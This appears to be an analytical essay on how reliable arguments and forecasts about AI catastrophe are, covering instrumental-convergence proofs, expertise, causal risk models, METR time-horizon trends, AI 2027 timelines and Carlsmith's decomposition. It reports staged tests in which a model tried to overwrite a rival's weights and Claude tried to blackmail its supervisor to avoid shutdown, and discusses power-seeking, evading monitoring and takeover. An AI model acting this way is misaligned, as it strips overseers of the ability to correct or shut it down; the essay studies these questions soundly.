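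Most real choices involve trade-offs like this, so Tarsney thinks instrumental convergence may often predict little. It predicts more when an agent has a good chance of near-absolute power, meaning it could bring about almost any outcome with near-certainty. Almost any goal would make such power attractive, unless the agent's prospects were already very good or seeking it meant giving up a great deal. If future AI systems instead face many powerful rivals, as people and countries do now, the theory may predict little about their behaviour.

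Thorstad examines an earlier proof that Alexander Turner and colleagues published in 2021. In their model, an AI system moves between states and receives a reward in each. They showed that, in a certain sense, most ways of assigning rewards favour moves that keep more states within reach. Shutdown is a single state that the system can never leave, so most assignments favour avoiding it.

Thorstad replaces the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states in which the system does things like count sheep. The system can move freely within Dreamland but can never leave. If Dreamland is large enough, Turner's theorem implies that most reward assignments favour going there. Either engineers could make AI systems safe by offering them a Dreamland, or the number of available states is a poor guide to how a system will behave. The second is much more plausible, so counting states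 can't show that real systems will resist shutdown.

Other philosophers have questioned different parts of the argument. Sharadin's *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* points out that the argument needs an account of what it means to promote a goal. *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* (Southan, Ward and Semler, 2025) argues that a rational agent need not preserve its goals, although Gallow had found a bias towards doing so. Finding these gaps did not require a record of predicting AI catastrophes, and readers who can follow the reasoning can check them without one.

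### What the proofs leave open

Gallow's and Tarsney's results assume ignorance about an AI system's goals, but engineers don't choose goals at random. Thorstad compares a trained system with a person who would help an old lady across the street and would never rob her. Giving this person the options of blackmail and murder greatly increases the number of possible values that favour crime, but hardly makes them more likely to commit one. Thorstad thinks training could similarly make harmful goals unlikely, however many are possible. Tarsney doesn't claim that real systems' goals will be close to random, and is unsure how hard it will be to train dangerous tendencies out of these systems.

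Alignment is the problem of giving AI systems the goals people want them to have. Failures can be harmless, as in Thorstad's example of a system that places slightly too much value on people drinking green tea. More serious failures have occurred in simple systems, including one that learned to collect keys instead of using them to open chests. Thorstad doubts that modern language models would misunderstand their goals so badly. When he told OpenAI's GPT-4o to imagine being a superintelligent computer with the sole aim of curing cancer as quickly as possible, the model refused to consider giving everyone tumours to speed up the research.

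That answer shows the model could recognise an obvious moral objection, but it is weak evidence of how a model would behave when pursuing a goal over many steps. In a reply to critics of their work on how humanity might survive AI, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne cite tests of more advanced models. In one, a model planned to replace a competitor's weights (the numbers that determine how a model behaves) with its own. In another, Anthropic's Claude tried to blackmail its supervisor to avoid shutdown.

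These results make it hard to argue that only very simple systems behave this way. But researchers set up the situations, so the tests can't show how often such behaviour would occur in ordinary use. They also don't show that a system would go as far as disempowering humanity.

Cappelen and colleagues accept that the force of instrumental convergence is still under investigation. They suggest asking how likely AI systems are to seek power and self-preservation, how likely people are to treat them very badly, and how likely a catastrophe would be if both happened. They say their case requires only that these considerations lower the chance of successful alignment by a few percentage points. That is a modest requirement, but nobody has practised estimating the size of the reduction, including critics who say it is negligible.

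### Whether judging arguments takes practice

Judging whether a premise is plausible, or whether an argument has left something out, may itself take practice. *Are philosophers expert intuiters?* (Weinberg, Gonnerman, Buckner and colleagues, 2010) raises this sort of objection to philosophers who trust their own training. Whether the training works is an empirical question, and research on expertise suggests that people are not very good at predicting who will become an expert or under what circumstances.

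Weinberg and colleagues wrote about intuitions, but their objection extends to reasoning. They also considered whether philosophers might have better theories or better thinking skills, and doubted that philosophers get the feedback needed to develop either. People in most professions get some feedback and believe it is enough, but in many professions they are wrong. Someone who has spent ten years reading arguments about AI could likewise feel much better at judging them without having improved.

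Bach explains in *In Defence of Armchair Expertise* that practice may fail to help because people can learn from feedback only if they, or whoever trains them, can tell success from failure. A quack doctor can give pupils immediate, clear feedback until they are very good at applying snake oil, but their patients won't get better. Similarly, a group that admires clever arguments for AI doom, or clever dismissals of it, could train its members to produce them without improving their judgment about AI.

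Bach distinguishes between skill at using philosophical tools and skill at reaching true conclusions. Teachers can correct a student who misuses a distinction or commits a fallacy, so professional philosophers are reliably better than novices at using the tools. But philosophers who are equally good at this often reach opposite conclusions. Noticing that "the system will seek it" doesn't follow from "this would be useful" requires only the first kind of skill, while deciding that there is a 30% chance that an AI system will seek dangerous amounts of power also requires the second.

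### Bach's defence of theoretical skill

In the other paper, Bach argues that research on feedback has mostly involved predicting events, intervening in a situation or sorting things into existing categories. In one kind of experiment, people have to discover a hidden rule for sorting cards, such as putting blue triangles on the left, and they struggle unless someone tells them which cards they have sorted correctly. Philosophers more often have to work out what the categories should be, and Bach thinks this depends less on direct feedback.

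Bach finds evidence that, even without much direct feedback, experts are better than novices at knowing what to look for, noticing when two problems share a structure, understanding the significance of rare events and imagining hypothetical cases. In one study, expert stock analysts did better than novices partly because they were better at judging how unusual events, such as the death of a chief executive, would affect a company's shares.

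A study of Hodgkin's disease, a cancer of the lymphatic system, illustrates the first of these skills. Expert doctors examined biopsies from 193 patients, recorded features of each and rated the overall severity of each case. Their overall ratings had almost no correlation with how long the patients lived, but a statistical formula could predict survival from the features they had recorded. The doctors knew which features to look for but couldn't combine them into a good prediction.

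People who study AI may be in a similar position. They may correctly see that it matters how systems acquire goals and whether engineers can detect deception, but combine these considerations badly when they estimate the risk. They also have no past catastrophes from which to build a formula. The doctors may have learned which features mattered from earlier medical research, so their case isn't a pure example of skill without feedback.

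Bach also suggests that philosophers can get feedback from the qualities of their theories. A theory that explains many things with few assumptions may be more likely to describe something real. Aristotle's category of everything beyond the Moon's orbit explained nothing, which was a sign that it didn't correspond to a real kind of thing. Bach assumes that simplicity and unifying power are signs of truth, and acknowledges that some philosophers consider them merely convenient.

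Simplicity and explanatory power may be a poor guide to predictions about AI. "Power helps with almost any goal" is a simple idea that explains a lot, but so is "people always learn to control new technology". Tetlock's "hedgehogs", who relied on a simple, unifying idea, forecast worse than his "foxes", who drew on many ideas. A simple theory may correctly describe a general tendency without showing which of several tendencies will prevail in a particular case.

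Bach's defence may help someone who is working out what "power" means or which considerations are relevant. It doesn't support that person's judgment about whether AI systems will disempower humanity. That judgment is a prediction, even when a philosopher makes it, and Bach accepts that predictive skill needs direct feedback.

### How people come across arguments

The forecaster Nuño Sempere considers AI an important existential risk but is uneasy about estimates as high as an 80% chance of doom by 2070. One reason is that people encounter arguments that someone looked for, found convincing and passed on, rather than a random sample. Sempere also thinks that long chains of reasoning become less certain when they rely on imprecise concepts.

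Selection can make one side seem stronger even when neither side has better arguments. Suppose 20 people each write an argument that AI is dangerous, and two people each write an argument that it is safe. The arguments are equally good on average, and how convincing they seem follows the same bell curve on both sides. On average, the most convincing of the 20 will be 1.87 standard deviations above the mean, while the better of the two will be only 0.56 above it. A reader who compares the best argument from each side will probably lean towards thinking AI is dangerous. If an industry paid 20 people to write reassuring arguments and only two people wrote warnings, the reader would probably lean the other way.

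Sempere's objection is a reason to be wary of feeling persuaded, but it doesn't refute any particular argument. Tarsney's proofs are valid or invalid regardless of how many people were looking for them. Selection matters more when readers have to judge whether a premise is plausible or whether something is missing. Nobody has measured how many people have searched for arguments on each side or how hard they tried, so readers can't easily tell how much to adjust for it. They can at least look for the best critics of whatever has persuaded them.

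### When only experts can recognise experts

Many people can't follow Tarsney's proofs and have to rely on someone who can. Nguyen's *Cognitive Islands and Runaway Echo Chambers* examines subjects in which people need expertise to recognise an expert. In most subjects, outsiders have some way to check whether someone is an expert. They can ask a self-proclaimed axe-thrower to hit a target. They can't judge a particle physicist's work directly, but nuclear engineers rely on particle physics, and anyone can see that nuclear reactors work.

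Nguyen calls a subject a cognitive island if outsiders have no such test and no other subject with a test depends on it. Likely examples include morality and art. AI risk is at least partly like this, although Nguyen doesn't discuss it. Outsiders can see that AI companies' products work, which is a reason to trust the companies' engineers about how to build those products. But today's products would work just as well if the engineers were wrong about whether future systems will seek power. Other parts of the subject are easier to check, because mathematicians can verify the proofs and researchers can repeat the experiments on language models.

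On a cognitive island, people's mistakes can lead them to trust the wrong experts, who then reinforce those mistakes. Nguyen calls this a runaway echo chamber and stresses that it can trap people who are neither lazy nor dishonest. Someone who starts out thinking AI takeover is absurd will probably find dismissive experts the most sensible, while someone who starts out terrified may find the most alarmed ones the most perceptive. Both could read widely and become more confident without becoming more accurate.

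Nguyen argues that expert advice can still be useful on such islands, because people whose judgment is already fairly good can often choose good advisers and learn from them. But advice is unlikely to correct people who start out badly wrong, because they will probably choose bad advisers.

### What argument alone can justify

A single counterexample shows that an inference is invalid. Gallow's billionaire shows that a goal can be useful without anyone being likely to pursue it. But a lack of proof that AI systems will seek power doesn't show that they won't, and Thorstad claims only that the leading arguments fail to establish the danger. Tarsney points out that even a 50% chance that the first superintelligent system would seek power would be "more than enough to worry about".

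Argument can also make it reasonable to take a possibility seriously. Near-absolute power would serve most goals, and some advanced models have already resisted shutdown in tests. Anyone who dismisses the danger therefore needs a reason to think that training will prevent such behaviour, other safeguards will contain it, or AI systems will never get the chance to gain that much power. Thorstad's remarks about training offer one possible reason, which people can test further.

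A valid argument also limits which probabilities a person can consistently hold. Suppose a conclusion follows from three premises, and someone thinks each premise is 90% likely. The chance that at least one premise is false can't be more than 30%, so they must give the conclusion at least a 70% chance. Someone who gives the conclusion only 5% must give at least one premise about 68% or less. A sceptic who can't say which premise they doubt has a problem, even if nobody involved has a track record.

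But logic doesn't determine how likely the premises are. If someone gives each of the three premises a 60% chance, the argument no longer guarantees any probability above zero for the conclusion. In the argument about AI, the least certain premises concern how often training will produce dangerous goals and how far systems will go to achieve them. To put a precise probability on these, people need evidence about how AI systems behave and a tested way to extrapolate from it to systems that don't exist yet.

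## Whether a causal model can replace experience

Nobody has seen a large asteroid strike the Earth and cause a global catastrophe, but governments pay astronomers to estimate the chance of one, and few people dismiss the estimates as guesses. The estimates come from a causal model, which describes how causes produce an outcome and so lets people work out the outcome in cases they haven't seen. It is reasonable to trust such a model about an unobserved event if people have tested its parts on other cases, know the rules by which the parts combine, and use the model only within the range where those rules hold.

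### Asteroids

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor explain why they trust estimates of the risk from asteroids. Scientists have observed thousands of small impacts, and impacts become rarer in a regular way as their energy increases. Suppose each tenfold increase in energy makes an impact eight times rarer. If an impact with a certain energy happens once a year, one with ten thousand times that energy should happen about once in 8⁴ years, or roughly every 4,000 years. Scientists then estimate how much energy would cause a global catastrophe, and use this pattern to estimate how often an impact that large should happen.

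Extrapolating this far is less risky because astronomers can also check the curve in between by counting large asteroids through telescopes and large craters on the Moon. Either count could show that the curve bends.

To estimate whether a particular asteroid will hit Earth, astronomers apply the theory of gravity to its measured position and speed. They have tested that theory on planets and moons for centuries, and more recently on spacecraft. They have therefore had plenty of feedback, although none of it came from a global catastrophe.

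### Two bomb calculations

In 1942 the physicist Edward Teller, working on what became the Manhattan Project, suggested that an atomic bomb might heat the air enough to fuse nitrogen nuclei. If fusion released energy faster than the hot air lost it, the reaction would spread through the whole atmosphere. Hans Bethe and others soon calculated that this wouldn't happen. Konopinski, Marvin and Teller set out the argument in *Ignition of the Atmosphere with Nuclear Bombs*, a report dated 1946, a year after the first test.

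The calculation compared the energy that hot nitrogen would gain from fusion with the energy it would lose, mostly as radiation from fast-moving electrons. Nobody had measured how readily nitrogen nuclei react at such temperatures, so the physicists assumed a rate near the highest they thought possible. Even then, the losses exceeded the gains, so any reaction would die out. The report still called for more work, because the argument was complicated and had little experimental support.

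On 1 March 1954 American scientists tested a hydrogen bomb, Castle Bravo, at Bikini Atoll. They expected it to yield 4 to 8 megatons, but it yielded 15. Fallout reached inhabited islands and a Japanese fishing boat, and one of the boat's crew died. The bomb's fuel contained two forms of lithium. The designers had counted on lithium-6 to produce more fuel for fusion and had treated lithium-7 as nearly inert, but the explosion broke up the lithium-7 as well. *Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) blames the designers' model, because the designers understood the physics but left out a reaction that mattered.

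Expert nuclear physicists made both calculations, knowing that mistakes could be terrible. The ignition calculation was safer because it only had to show which of two quantities was larger, and its assumptions tended to overstate the danger, so a small omission would not have changed the answer. The Castle Bravo designers needed a specific number and had no such margin.

But pessimistic assumptions protect only against errors in the quantities someone has thought to include. If the air had contained some equivalent of lithium-7, the worst-case reaction rate for nitrogen would not have allowed for it. Before the first test, the physicists could not learn from experience whether they had missed something. They could only look for missing processes and ask others to look too.

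### The chance that the argument is wrong

Ord and colleagues turned this worry into a formula. Let X be the catastrophe and A the claim that the argument about its probability is sound. Then

P(X) = P(X|A) × P(A) + P(X|not A) × P(not A).

A safety report provides only P(X|A), the chance of catastrophe if its argument is sound. Suppose that chance is one in a million, the argument has a 1% chance of containing a serious flaw, and the chance of catastrophe is one in a thousand if it does. The total is

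0.000001 × 0.99 + 0.001 × 0.01 ≈ 0.000011.

This is eleven times the report's figure, and about 91% of it comes from the possibility of a flaw. Making the report's calculation more precise would hardly change the total.

Assuming a 1% chance of a flaw is not especially pessimistic. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers would be retracted if every journal received as much scrutiny as the best ones. Many flawed papers are never retracted, so the rate of serious flaws is probably higher, though it may be lower in physics than in medicine.

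"Probing the Improbable" divides the possible flaws into errors of theory, model and calculation. Lord Kelvin made an error of theory when he estimated that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old, because nobody then knew that radioactive decay heats it. An error of modelling led the designers of the Castle Bravo nuclear test to underestimate its yield. An error of calculation lost NASA a Mars probe in 1999, when one piece of software used imperial units and another expected metric.

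Their main example is the safety case for a particle collider at Brookhaven. Some people feared it would create "strange matter" that could turn the whole planet into more of the same. An influential analysis put the risk below two in a billion per year of operation, but the argument had about 30 steps. If each step had a one in 10,000 chance of error, the chance of at least one error would be about 0.3%, over a million times the estimated risk.

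The argument had a gap because it relied partly on the Earth having survived similar natural collisions, and nobody would be here to notice if it hadn't. Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed this out after the collider had been running for five years. When they corrected the argument, they put the risk even lower, at less than one in a trillion per year. Finding a flaw in the argument therefore doesn't show that the danger is real.

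Independent arguments can reduce the risk of relying on a flawed one. In 2008 physicists gave three reasons why black holes made by the Large Hadron Collider would not destroy the Earth. The black holes should evaporate almost at once. If they didn't, known physics suggests they would keep their electric charge, so the Earth would already have stopped similar ones made by cosmic rays, and it has survived. If that reasoning also failed, dangerous black holes would already have destroyed dense stars that astronomers can still see. If each argument had a 1% chance of failing, and the failures were independent, the chance that all three failed would be one in a million. Arguments from the same community may share mistakes, so the real chance is probably higher.

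Narayanan and Kapoor are more sceptical. No model can estimate the chance that it is wrong, or how large the risk would be if it were, so they say that any forecaster who allows for these possibilities ends up guessing. They are right that someone has to judge both numbers, but even a rough judgment can show that an estimate is too confident. Anyone who keeps the estimate of one in a million has to believe that the product of the two numbers, P(X|not A) × P(not A), is well below one in a million, and should be able to explain why.

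The correction matters most for extreme estimates. Someone who puts the risk from AI at 10% has little reason to worry about a one in a thousand chance of error in their argument. That chance matters much more if they put the risk at one in a million, or at 99.99%, since a flaw in the argument for 99.99% would bring the estimate down.

### Estimating AI from the brain

The best-known causal model of AI's arrival is Ajeya Cotra's *Forecasting TAI with Biological Anchors* (2020), written for Open Philanthropy. Cotra estimated how much computation it would take to train a transformative AI system and when someone could afford it.

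Cotra estimated the computation needed to train transformative AI by using several "anchors". If a brain performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second, it performs about 10²⁴ in its first 10⁹ seconds, or 32 years, and this total was one low anchor. A high anchor, about 10⁴¹, was all the computation that animals' nervous systems had performed during evolution. Cotra gave most of the probability to anchors in between, based on how much training a neural network roughly as powerful as the brain might need. Cotra then projected falling hardware prices, more efficient training methods and growing budgets, and reached a median arrival date of about 2050.

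Researchers had measured the price of hardware and past gains in efficiency. They had only rough estimates of the brain's computing power, and Cotra had to judge which anchor was relevant. The anchors differ by a factor of 10¹⁷, so the choice of anchor affects the answer far more than the measurements do. Narayanan and Kapoor call the assumptions of such models far more tenuous than those of asteroid models.

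The measurable part of Cotra's forecast has since turned out too cautious. Cotra assumed that better methods would halve the computation needed for a given result every two to three years. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho et al., 2024) estimated that for language models it had halved about every eight months. Over ten years, halving every two and a half years makes training 16 times as efficient, while halving every eight months makes it about 33,000 times as efficient. In 2022 Cotra moved the forecast's median earlier, to about 2040.

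Cotra had written down a rate that other people could measure, so when it turned out to be wrong, they could tell which way to move the date. A bare guess of "2050" could not have provided that feedback. The error did not show whether the brain is a good guide to how much computation is needed. Nobody will learn that before transformative AI arrives, and it may remain unclear afterward.

### METR's trend

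METR, a non-profit organisation that tests AI systems, measures their abilities more directly. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced the "time horizon", which is the length of task an AI system can complete with a 50% success rate. The length of a task is how long it takes a human expert. The paper found that time horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and perhaps faster since 2024.

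METR pays skilled professionals to attempt software, machine learning and cybersecurity tasks, and records how long they take when they succeed. It then runs an AI system on the same tasks and fits a curve of the form

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β),

where t is the human time, h is the time horizon and β is how sharply success falls off on longer tasks. When t equals h, the chance is one half. If β is 1, the system succeeds 80% of the time on tasks a quarter as long.

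Most of the inputs are therefore measurements, though METR has to estimate the human time for some tasks, according to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. Choosing the tasks also involves judgment. Unlike most jobs, the tasks are self-contained and a computer can score them, and AI systems did worse on the messier ones. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) applied the method to other areas, including self-driving and computer use, and found similar exponential growth but very different time horizons.

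This trend is not a causal model because it doesn't explain why the time horizon doubles, so it can't be used to predict when the doubling will slow down or speed up. METR chose an exponential because it fitted the data up to March 2025 much better than a straight line or a hyperbola, which rises to infinity on a particular date. It rejected an S-shaped curve because growth showed no sign of slowing, and small changes in the data would have produced very different ceilings. In a 2025 talk summarised by AI Engineer, METR's Joel Becker defended such trends as useful defaults because they had persisted as AI systems grew enormously. But he said that slower growth in computing power could flatten the trend, and that another invention as important as the transformer, the design behind today's language models, could steepen it.

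The trend in time horizons has steepened so far. METR updated its tests in January 2026, adding longer tasks and removing faulty ones. The blog post *METR Time Horizons* notes that doubling every seven months means growing about 3.3-fold a year, and puts the newer rate at about tenfold a year.

That month Cotra, who now works at METR, used the trend to forecast the longest time horizon any model would have by the end of 2026. The best model at the time had a time horizon of about five hours, and the long-run trend implied a little under 20. Cotra raised this to 24 hours to allow for recent acceleration (Cotra 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*). Within weeks, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6, with an estimated time horizon of about 12 hours. By early March, Cotra thought the forecast was much too conservative.

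The estimate for Opus 4.6 was very uncertain, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours, because METR had few tasks long enough to challenge it. By May, METR was warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. Becker had foreseen that if time horizons kept doubling, writing and checking longer tasks would eventually take longer than the time between one model and the next. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported for METR, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, that the abilities most relevant to AI research were also getting harder to measure. Faster progress therefore gives forecasters more outcomes to learn from, but makes each one harder to measure.

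### The AI 2027 timelines model

The scenario *AI 2027*, published in April 2025, came with a forecast of when AI would outperform the best human programmers. One of the forecast's methods extended METR's time horizon to the estimated level such a system would need. The starting point and recent doubling time came from measurements. The method relied on judgment for how long a time horizon was needed, whether the doublings would speed up, and how much AI would accelerate its own development.

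In *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models* (2025), a physicist who blogs as titotal mainly criticized a curve to which the model gave substantial weight. On this curve, each doubling of the time horizon takes 10% less time than the one before. If the first doubling takes five months, the next takes 4.5, then 4.05, and so on. An endless series of doublings takes 5/(1 − 0.9), or 50 months, so the time horizon becomes infinite in just over four years, whatever its starting value.

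On this curve, the measured starting point matters surprisingly little. If AI needs to reach a time horizon of one working month, or about 167 hours, it takes about 31 months starting from 15 minutes and about 43 months starting from one second. A starting time horizon 900 times shorter therefore delays the result by only about a year, whereas with a constant doubling time of five months it would delay it by about four years. So the forecast depended heavily on a judgment about the shape of the curve, although it appeared to rest on METR's measurements.

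Titotal also argued that past data gave little support for this shape, and METR's finding that an exponential fitted better than a hyperbola supports this. But *Have AI capabilities accelerated?*, by Epoch AI, found strong evidence of acceleration in later data. It fitted several curves to four measures of ability, including the time horizon, and tested how well each curve predicted data it had not been fitted to. Three of the four measures showed the acceleration. Epoch AI thinks the cause was the introduction of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. One new method could speed up progress once without making every doubling faster than the last.

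The authors accepted some of titotal's criticisms and revised the model. Titotal was a volunteer, and such checks are still rare. Sarma and colleagues found that influential models of AI progress lack independent validation, and recommended the kind of adversarial scrutiny that climate models receive.

In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measured quantities were advancing at about 65% of the pace the scenario had described. A preliminary update in July raised this to about 75%. Progress was slower than in the scenario but far faster than most forecasters had expected.

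By then the group had replaced the original timelines model with the AI Futures Model, which also represents how AI speeds up AI research. Its first target was an "automated coder", a system good enough that an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write code. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median date for an automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028. Their reasons were mostly new measurements from METR and a shorter doubling time based on them. But Kokotajlo also reduced the time horizon an automated coder would need from three years to one, because he found Opus 4.6 so impressive. With a constant doubling time of four months, that change alone would bring the date forward by about six months.

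In August 2026, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead acknowledged in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that nobody knows what time horizon an automated coder would need, or whether any finite one would be enough. They added two other ways to estimate when automated coders will arrive. One used AI companies' revenue. The other, which they preferred, used "uplift", meaning how much faster AI makes programmers. They projected how quickly the gain in speed would double, where working 1.5 times as fast with AI counts as a gain of 0.5. Uplift is closer than test scores to what they want to predict, but someone still has to decide how much uplift would amount to full automation.

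### When the rate of progress changed

The authors got a much larger surprise in November 2026, when METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR had spent eleven weeks examining data inside Anthropic to find out how much AI was speeding up the company's research.

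The public evidence comes mostly from Anthropic's version of an index that combines scores on many benchmarks. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR found the index growing at 1.9 times its earlier rate, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. A straight line fitted to the index in October 2025 and extended for a year would have predicted about half the progress that followed. The line might have fitted the earlier data very closely, but a close fit doesn't show whether the causes that produced those data will stay the same.

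METR thinks one of those causes did change. It is confident that faster growth in computing power does not explain the acceleration, and guesses that about 80% of the current speed-up comes from AI helping with the research. AI contributed little to its own development in the earlier data, much as the Castle Bravo designers thought lithium-7 would contribute little to the explosion.

The AI Futures Model did include this feedback, which gave its forecasters an advantage over anyone who only extended a trend line. But they badly underestimated how soon the effect would grow. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) calculates that METR's findings imply AI is making progress 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of the model had given under a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November. The forecasters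 considered several explanations for the error without reaching a firm conclusion. Other well-informed people also expected too small an effect. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

METR's figure ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when METR includes other companies' models (Lorica, 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*). Anthropic's earlier progress may also have been unusually slow, which would make its current progress look more exceptional. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders have to rely partly on METR's judgment.

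Forecasters are already using the estimate. Lifland and colleagues left their model unchanged but kept only the simulated histories that matched a 1.7-fold speed-up in November. In those histories, the median date at which AI could replace all of a company's human researchers was February 2027. The date was later when they also required a speed-up of only 1.2-fold in May. A simpler straight-line projection of the recent rate of progress gave July or September 2027. After considering all their methods, Lifland and colleagues all expected AI to reach this milestone in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, points out that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year.

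These forecasts deserve more weight than the dates that Armstrong and Sotala collected, because the forecasters state their assumptions and revise their forecasts when a measurement contradicts them. They still deserve less weight than astronomers' estimates, because the rules that govern AI progress, unlike gravity, have changed at least twice since 2024, first with reasoning models and again when AI began doing a substantial share of the research. The latest forecasts extend the new pattern well beyond the year or so in which anyone has observed it, so they could be wrong in either direction.

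### Predictable endings

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argue that superintelligent AI built with anything like present methods would kill everyone. They don't rely on any of these dates, and they can't say when or how it would happen. They think people can sometimes predict how a process will end even when they can't predict its path. Nobody can predict where each molecule in an ice cube dropped into hot water will go, but everyone knows that the ice will melt. A casual chess player can't predict the moves of the program Stockfish but can predict losing to it.

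The general point is correct, and it answers a common objection to Yudkowsky and Soares. It is a mistake to demand an exact story of how AI would kill people and then reject the conclusion because the story sounds unlikely. Each particular way of losing to Stockfish is also unlikely, but a human who plays it will almost certainly lose.

People have good reasons to be confident that ice will melt and that Stockfish will beat them at chess. Ice melts because there are overwhelmingly more arrangements of the molecules in which the heat has spread out than arrangements in which it hasn't. Physicists have tested the law that heat spreads out on countless other systems, and it holds wherever the molecules start. The chess prediction rests on experience, since Stockfish has a long record of beating people. Humanity has never faced a superintelligent opponent, so a near-certain prediction of the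 outcome needs a law about as secure as those of physics.

The closest candidate is instrumental convergence, but its predictions depend on how much power a system could gain and what goals it acquires in training. Changing either assumption can change the predicted outcome, unlike with the ice. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that present methods can't make harmful goals rare, because developers train AI systems instead of designing them and so can't choose the goals the systems end up with. This is a substantial argument, and people can test parts of it on existing models, but it is not yet an established law.

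Yudkowsky and Soares don't need a law of physics to show that catastrophe is likely, just as economists can reasonably expect a price ceiling to cause shortages despite some exceptions. They need a stronger law to support the near-certainty in their book's title. Suppose there is a 70% chance that their argument is sound, in which case the risk of catastrophe is 99%, and a 30% chance that it has a serious flaw, in which case the risk is 10%. Ord and colleagues' formula then gives 0.99 × 0.7 + 0.1 × 0.3, or about 72%. The inputs are only illustrative, but they show that a person can seriously doubt the argument and still be very worried.

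Optimists also predict an outcome without claiming to know how it will come about, as when they say that people will learn to control AI because they have always learned to control new technology. The past record gives this prediction some support, but no earlier technology could make plans of its own. Someone who uses that record to put the chance of catastrophe at one in a million needs a law just as secure as the one Yudkowsky and Soares need.

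### Models of losing control

Cotra, METR and the AI Futures Model all deal with when AI will gain certain abilities. None of their methods shows whether people would keep control of it. In their November update, Lifland and colleagues warned that companies are not on track to align an AI system that could replace their researchers. They may be right, but the warning didn't come from their timelines model, and even if all their dates were correct, that would be little evidence for it.

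A causal model of losing control of AI would need to include how often training produces dangerous goals, how often developers would notice, whether safeguards would stop a system that acted on those goals, and how much damage the system could do if the safeguards failed. Researchers have some measurements of how existing AI models behave in staged tests, but hardly any for systems that are better than people at most things. Such a system might also behave differently if it recognised a test.

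Nuclear engineers also had few catastrophes to learn from. When American regulators published the Reactor Safety Study in 1975, no commercial reactor had suffered a major meltdown. The study traced how failures of individual parts could combine into a disaster, and gave each failure a probability. Engineers could often observe how frequently a pump or valve failed, and they knew how the parts of a reactor fitted together. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman et al., 2026) explains that this approach works when people can list and limit the ways a system might fail, which they can't yet do for advanced AI. AI systems are general-purpose, work in open-ended settings and can fail in ways that hide the error. Researchers have described, in increasing detail, many ways that AI could cause a catastrophe, but they have few methods for estimating the probability of each.

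Jackson and colleagues describe one attempt to adapt the engineers' approach. It gives broad bands of risk instead of exact probabilities and records the assumptions behind them. This seems sensible given how few measurements there are. It makes disagreements easier to locate, though someone still has to judge which band is right.

Small failures might eventually help test models of AI catastrophe, as small impacts help test models of asteroid risk. Ord and colleagues recommend testing a model of rare disasters by checking whether it also predicts the number of smaller, more common ones. Researchers could count how often AI agents evade monitoring or exceed their permissions, and check whether a model of losing control of AI predicts those counts. But an AI system, unlike an asteroid, might behave well until it was powerful enough to take control. In that case, a low count of small failures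 would be no reassurance about a large one.

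## Whether splitting the question into checkable parts helps

Nobody can yet measure the chance of losing control of AI, but some parts of the question may be easier to judge than the whole. Decomposition splits a question into smaller ones and combines their answers, as the Reactor Safety Study did for nuclear accidents. If this worked for AI, people with no practice at judging catastrophes could use forecasting records for one part, experiments for another and established expertise for a third.

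If a catastrophe requires A, B and C all to be true, then

P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B | A) × P(C | A and B),

where the bar means "given". Each factor after the first has to assume that the earlier steps have already happened. Suppose a bridge and a nearby station each have a 10% chance of flooding tonight. Multiplying these gives a 1% chance that both flood. But they stand beside the same river, so if the bridge floods, the station almost certainly will too, and the chance of both is close to 10%.

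### Carlsmith's six premises

*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021), written for Open Philanthropy, splits up the risk in this way. It covers AI systems that outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring power (such as scientific research or military strategy), make and carry out plans, and understand what they could achieve by gaining power over people. Carlsmith calls these APS systems (advanced, planning, strategically aware).

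| Premise | Claim, assuming the premises above it | Carlsmith's estimate | Chance that all premises so far are true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timelines | By 2070 it will be possible and affordable to build APS systems. | 65% | 65% |
| Incentives | There will be strong incentives to build and use them. | 80% | 52% |
| Alignment difficulty | It will be much harder to build systems that never seek power in unintended ways than ones that would, but still look attractive to use. | 40% | 21% |
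| High-impact failures | Some systems will seek power in ways that together cause over $1 trillion of damage. | 65% | 14% |
| Disempowerment | This will grow until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power. | 40% | 5.4% |
| Catastrophe | That loss of power will be an existential catastrophe. | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith rounded the result to about 5%. In May 2022 he added a note that his estimate had risen to more than 10%, but he did not change the six original figures.

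The product covers only catastrophes in which all six premises are true. Someone might build a dangerous system out of scientific curiosity, for example, without any strong incentive. Carlsmith would add a percentage point or two for such cases, though he calls the adjustment unprincipled.

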